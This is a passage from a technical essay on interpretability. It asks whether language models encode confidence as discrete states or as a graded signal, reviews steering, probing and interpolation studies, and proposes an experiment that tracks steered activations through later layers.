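| Prompt template | Questions change groups when the wording changes | Repeat with several templates |
| Refusal wording or length | Members share phrases or have similar lengths | Record activations at the end of the question; match lengths |
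| A few very large dimensions | Groups vanish without those dimensions | Rescale or remove them |
| Scaling to equal length | Groups appear only after scaling | Repeat with unscaled activations |
| PCA arch | Arch survives when confidence values are shuffled | Use separate bins and held-out questions |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Wide gap in the plot, small gap in the activations | Measure the original distances; plot simulated data |

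Controls can also remove a real state if it correlates with the property they target. Suppose a model has two true confidence states at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. In an easy dataset, 90% of the questions are in the upper state, and in a hard dataset of the same size, 90% are in the lower one. The dataset means are +0.8 and −0.8. If a researcher subtracts each dataset's mean from its values and pools the results, the main group from the easy dataset moves to +0.2 and the main group from the hard one to −0.2. These two groups contain 90% of all the questions but are only two standard deviations apart, so they form a single peak. Analysing each dataset separately would have kept the original gap between the states.

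Laurito and colleagues designed their method to avoid this for truth. If the two activations in a pair are a + t and a − t, where t represents which statement is true, their average is a, so clustering the averages can't separate examples by t. This probably wouldn't work for confidence. A model that is unsure about a question is likely to be unsure whichever answer follows it, so confidence would remain in the average. The method could then cluster examples by real confidence states and normalise those states away.

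Other controls can also hide real discrete states. Recording activations before the request for a rating would miss a state that forms only when the model evaluates its answer. Excluding refusals could remove most of the questions that put the model in a "don't know" state. To measure this risk, a researcher can add an artificial two-state signal to the activations, with the same relation to topic or wording that confidence has, and then apply the control. If the artificial states disappear, failing to find clusters after that control is not evidence that the model has none.

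## Whether behaviour jumps or changes gradually under intervention

Clusters in recorded activations show where activations tend to lie, but not whether the model processes the groups as separate states. Researchers can test this more directly by placing an activation between the "sure" and "unsure" centroids and following it through the remaining layers. If the model maintains discrete states, later layers should move the activation towards one of them, whereas under a continuous code it should stay in between. Most experiments so far have measured the model's answers instead, but answers can jump even under a continuous code and change smoothly even under a discrete one.

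### What a pull would look like

Let t be an activation's position along the line between the centroids, with −1 for unsure and +1 for sure. A simple rule that maintains two states is

t(new) = 1.5t − 0.5t³

An activation that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995 over six layers, and one that starts at −0.2 ends near −1. The two start 0.4 apart and finish almost 2 apart, while activations that start at 0.8 and 1 end in nearly the same place. The layers stretch the middle of the range and compress both ends. An activation at exactly 0 stays there, so a researcher has to test several positions, not just the midpoint.

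If a researcher placed an artificial activation between two groups and later layers did not move it towards either one, that would be weaker evidence against discrete states than such movement would be for them. Earlier layers might sort questions into the two groups and later layers might only pass the result along. The artificial activation would then stay where the researcher put it.

### An S-curve from a steady cause, and a smooth curve from jumps

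The logit of an answer with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose steering raises the logit steadily from −4 to 4. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve, changing fastest near a logit of 0. If the model always gives the more probable of two replies, its behaviour changes abruptly when the logit passes 0. This could happen with Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals.

Averages can also hide abrupt switches, which is a problem for the studies that steered stated confidence. If 100 questions each switch abruptly at a different steering strength, and those strengths follow a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the average follows nearly the same curve as if each question had changed gradually along a logistic curve.

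| Steering strength | Graded response: probability on every question | Abrupt response: questions that have switched |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 2 of 100 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 12 of 100 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 88 of 100 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 98 of 100 |

No analysis of the averages could separate the two columns. Researchers need logits for individual questions, because logits don't have the bend that the probability scale adds. They also need activations from later layers, because a jump in one question's logit shows that something in the model responded abruptly, but not what.

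### Steering and examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer the clearest example of sudden behaviour with a steady cause. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. Before each question they showed it up to 128 examples of answers in the same character, and they also steered it with a difference-of-means vector. Their model of the result is

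log-odds of an answer in character = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the starting tendency, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data.

For example, if a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering before an answer in character becomes the more likely one. It needs nine with m = 1 and four with m = 2. At nine examples, raising m from 0 to 2 increases the probability of an answer in character from 27% to 73%. If only the more likely answer were recorded, this would look like a sudden and complete change of character, even though the log-odds change smoothly with both m and the number of examples.

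Across five sets of statements, the formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples were needed for the switch, with a correlation of 0.97. The formula stopped predicting behaviour accurately at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

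This is good evidence that a sudden change does not require discrete states, but it does not show that the model's behaviour changes gradually on each question. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour and note that it fits averages better than it fits the raw data, so the averaging problem applies here too. They also studied a model's adopted character, not its confidence.

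### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on confidence, testing abstention in four phases. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

1. The model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded its calibrated confidence (the adjusted token probability of its choice) and, in a separate run, its stated confidence.
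2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it had that option.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its phase 1 confidence was low. The abstention rate changed gradually with confidence, falling from 75% to 25% on the fitted curve as confidence rose by about 45 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a soft threshold, but a sharp threshold could equally produce this curve if it differed between questions or if confidence was measured imperfectly.

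Small steering interventions in phase 3 had a large effect on how often Gemma abstained. The steering vector was 3% of the typical length of an activation, scaled by a factor of 0.5 to 2 in either direction. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The abstention rate fell almost in a straight line as steering moved from low to high confidence (r = −0.99). However, the rate is an average over 500 questions and 11 layers, so it would look much the same if Gemma switched abruptly on each question.

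The researchers split the effect of steering into a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, which accounted for 67% of it, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision, which accounted for 26%. The first figure is less informative than it seems because Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than each of the four answers. A shift in the margin between them is therefore very close to the decision itself. The researchers also built the steering vector from questions where this margin was large or small, so the vector may partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining. A vector built from phase 1 activations, where abstaining was not an option, would better separate confidence from that preference.

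Phase 4 gives the best support for a graded signal. At every instructed threshold, GPT-4o's phase 1 confidence predicted whether it abstained. The effects of confidence and threshold were roughly additive, with a 10-point increase in confidence offsetting an 18-point increase in the threshold. If the model had only a "sure" and an "unsure" state, confidence should no longer help predict abstention once the state is known. The researchers did not test this possibility, but they could use their existing data to compare an observer model that has two or three levels of confidence with a continuous one, as Gorea and colleagues did for people.

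They also trained linear probes on Gemma's activations in phase 1, at the last token before the answer. At layer 37, the probes reached an R² of 0.39 for stated confidence and 0.58 for calibrated confidence. If confidence were evenly spread, a code with two equally common states could reach 0.75, so neither result rules out a discrete code.

The probe results are evidence against a single confidence variable, whether it is a graded quantity or a pair of states. If both measures were noisy readings of one such variable, with unrelated errors, the correlation between them should be about √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48. The reported figures imply a correlation of only about 0.35. Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the representation has several dimensions.

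A graded signal with a threshold at the output is the simplest account of these experiments. But the evidence for it is mostly behavioural, and nobody tracked the steered activations through later layers to see whether they stayed intermediate.

### Steering before and after a model commits

A model that reasons step by step may be open to several answers at first and settle on one later. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether steering works better before the model settles. At each token of a solution by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, they swapped in other likely tokens and let the model finish many times to estimate the probability of each final answer from there. They then steered the model towards a chosen answer from each token onwards, generated ten continuations, and measured the effect of steering as the share that reached that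 answer minus its original probability.

In one problem, a book is sold first at a 10% profit and then at a lower price. Steering the model towards the answer "3% profit" worked fairly well until it wrote the word "loss", and hardly at all after that. The probability of that answer without steering fell at the same token. Across tokens in this problem, steering success and the unsteered probability had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over all four problems tested was 0.64.

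Steering that shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every token would also produce the abrupt drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model has entered a committed state. Adding 2 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 88%. Adding 2 to a logit of −6 raises it only from 0.2% to 1.8%, a change that ten continuations would rarely detect. The change at "loss" may also be abrupt because the word is either present or absent, and every later token can attend to it once it appears. Zur and colleagues could separate these explanations by reporting how much steering changes the log-odds at each token. If the change were as large after "loss" as before it, the model would be just as easy to steer but further from the decision boundary.

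In a second experiment, they trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from the activation at each token. The probes did better with Llama's own activations than with those of a Gemma model that read the same text (a KL divergence of 0.11 against 0.19). Llama's activations therefore seem to hold some information about alternative answers that the written reasoning does not reveal. A probe that predicts intermediate probabilities is some evidence that uncertainty is graded, though averaging over a few discrete states could also produce them.

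### Jumps between almost any two activations

Interpolation experiments do find abrupt changes inside models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced the activation at the last token with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They measured how far the final layer's activation moved. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output of a small Qwen model hardly changed at first, then jumped and levelled off again. The difference between the logits of the two likely next words followed a similar course, so the probability scale alone did not cause the jump. With similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change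 was close to linear.

Larger models and longer training made the jumps sharper, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, the family used in most of the steering work on confidence.

A jump between a question the model is confident about and one it is unsure about would therefore not be surprising, and might have nothing to do with confidence. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) make this problem more acute in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations around a circle, which keeps their length constant, and measured how much the output of the next few layers changed per degree. Where the output changes slowly, the layers are compressing differences, as at the two ends of the toy rule above. The stretches where it changes quickly are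 barriers between these regions.

Two activations from random places in ordinary text typically had a barrier between them, while two synthetic activations with matching statistics typically did not. The height of the barrier separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996 in the three models tested. If nearly any two activations from ordinary text have a barrier between them, a barrier between two confidence levels is not evidence of discrete confidence states.

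Some of the compressed regions correspond to recognisable properties. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers and refusals on safety grounds occupied separate regions along a refusal direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region made the model decline to explain why the sky is blue. To steer from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues chose a separate strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the Chinese region. On general web text, this raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% with the best fixed strength to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but it suggests the regions affect the model's behaviour.

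They interpret the pull as error correction, which returns unusual activations to regions the model can handle. In support of this, synthetic activations often shrink as they pass through a layer, whereas natural ones usually grow, and after several layers the synthetic ones behave more like natural ones. Error correction could also affect the interpolation test, because a point between two centroids may be unusual. If the code is curved, the point lies off the curve, as in Sarfati and colleagues' steering of number forecasts. A correction could then return it to a natural activation of intermediate confidence, so a pull is evidence of discrete states only if it leads to one of the two centroids.

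The model is also more sensitive to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they could rotate an activation before a late layer responded strongly. Directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, needed a smaller rotation than mixtures of two such directions. With the typical exponent of 2.3 in their model of the response, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either one alone. Random directions showed no such difference. The effect is small, but a confidence direction could produce a sharper response than a random one merely because it is meaningful.

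An informal forum post from 2026 reports "walls" between types of response in Gemma 3 27B, which readers could mistake for evidence of confidence states. Its writers recorded layer-40 activations for 207 prompts and found five groups, one of which held confident factual completions such as "The capital of France is". In one test, they replaced the France prompt's activation with blends of its own and that of a prompt describing a cat on a mat, moving from the first to the second in 11 steps. The model gave the same list of capitals up to the halfway point and the same description of French landmarks from the next step onwards.

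The post's method cannot support its conclusion because it compares generated text, which stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable. A control pair within the confident group also switched, from European capitals to the Nile. The groups differ in format and subject as well as confidence, and the post tests only five pairs.

The post's evidence for empty space between the groups is also weak. It links each prompt to its eight nearest neighbours and reports that the shortest route between groups is about three times as long as the straight line. In thousands of dimensions, points can all be about equally far apart, and any route of three links is then about three times as long as the direct one, whether or not there is a gap between the groups. The ratio within groups was exactly 1 only because those prompts were directly linked. The post itself reports no tendency for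 activations to move towards the centre of a group over the next 40 tokens.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have moved activations between confidence centroids and followed them through later layers. The first step in such a study would be to compute the low- and high-confidence centroids, μ_low and μ_high, from one set of questions, at a layer and position where steering is known to change confidence, such as the line break after Gemma's answer.

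Inserting a blend of the centroids themselves would erase the question, since averaging removes whatever is specific to it. It is better to move each new question's own activation h:

h(s) = h + (s − s₀)·(μ_high − μ_low)

Here s₀ is the question's original position along the line, s is its new position, and the centroids lie at 0 and 1. The researcher would try perhaps 21 values of s and rescale each result to the original length of h.

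At every later layer, the researcher would recompute the activation's position using centroids from unsteered questions at that layer. The added vector persists unchanged in the residual stream unless later layers counteract or amplify it. The altered activation can also affect later tokens through attention, so the researcher would need to take the same measurement at the token just before the rating and record the logits of the possible ratings.

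| Code | Position in later layers as s rises | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rises steadily | None |
| Curved | Rises smoothly | Towards the activations of real middling questions |
| Discrete, with states that later layers maintain | Stays near one state, then jumps to the next | Possible if the states do not lie in a row |

Several comparisons would show whether a jump has anything to do with confidence.

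- **Matched random directions.** Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The result has the statistics of a real difference of means but no shared concept, which makes it a stricter control than a random vector.
- **Equal confidence.** Moving activations between two topics on which the model is equally sure shows how large a jump any change of content produces.
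- **Real middling questions.** If these stay in the middle while the steered activations leave it, the model is probably correcting an unnatural input.
- **Known cases.** The test should find a jump between English and Chinese, and a gradual change for the mean of a list of numbers.

The steered activations also have to stay within their natural range. At layer 25 of Gemma, the activations of most pairs of ordinary questions are less than 4 degrees apart, so a jump that appears only after a rotation of 30 degrees would be weak evidence of how the model represents doubt. We can also check how much the activations grow in length, which Finlayson and colleagues used to separate natural from synthetic activations very well at some layers. If h(s) grows like an unaltered activation, it is more likely to be one the model could have produced.

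A continuous code that later layers compress near both ends would be the hardest alternative to exclude because, like discrete states, it gives a steep middle and two flat ends. To tell them apart, a researcher could start the same question at 0.85 and at 0.90. Layers that maintain discrete states should keep shrinking the gap until almost nothing remains, while a compressed continuous code should leave a small gap that still affects the logits. Even a very small gap would be measurable, because repeated runs of a model on the same input can be made almost identical.
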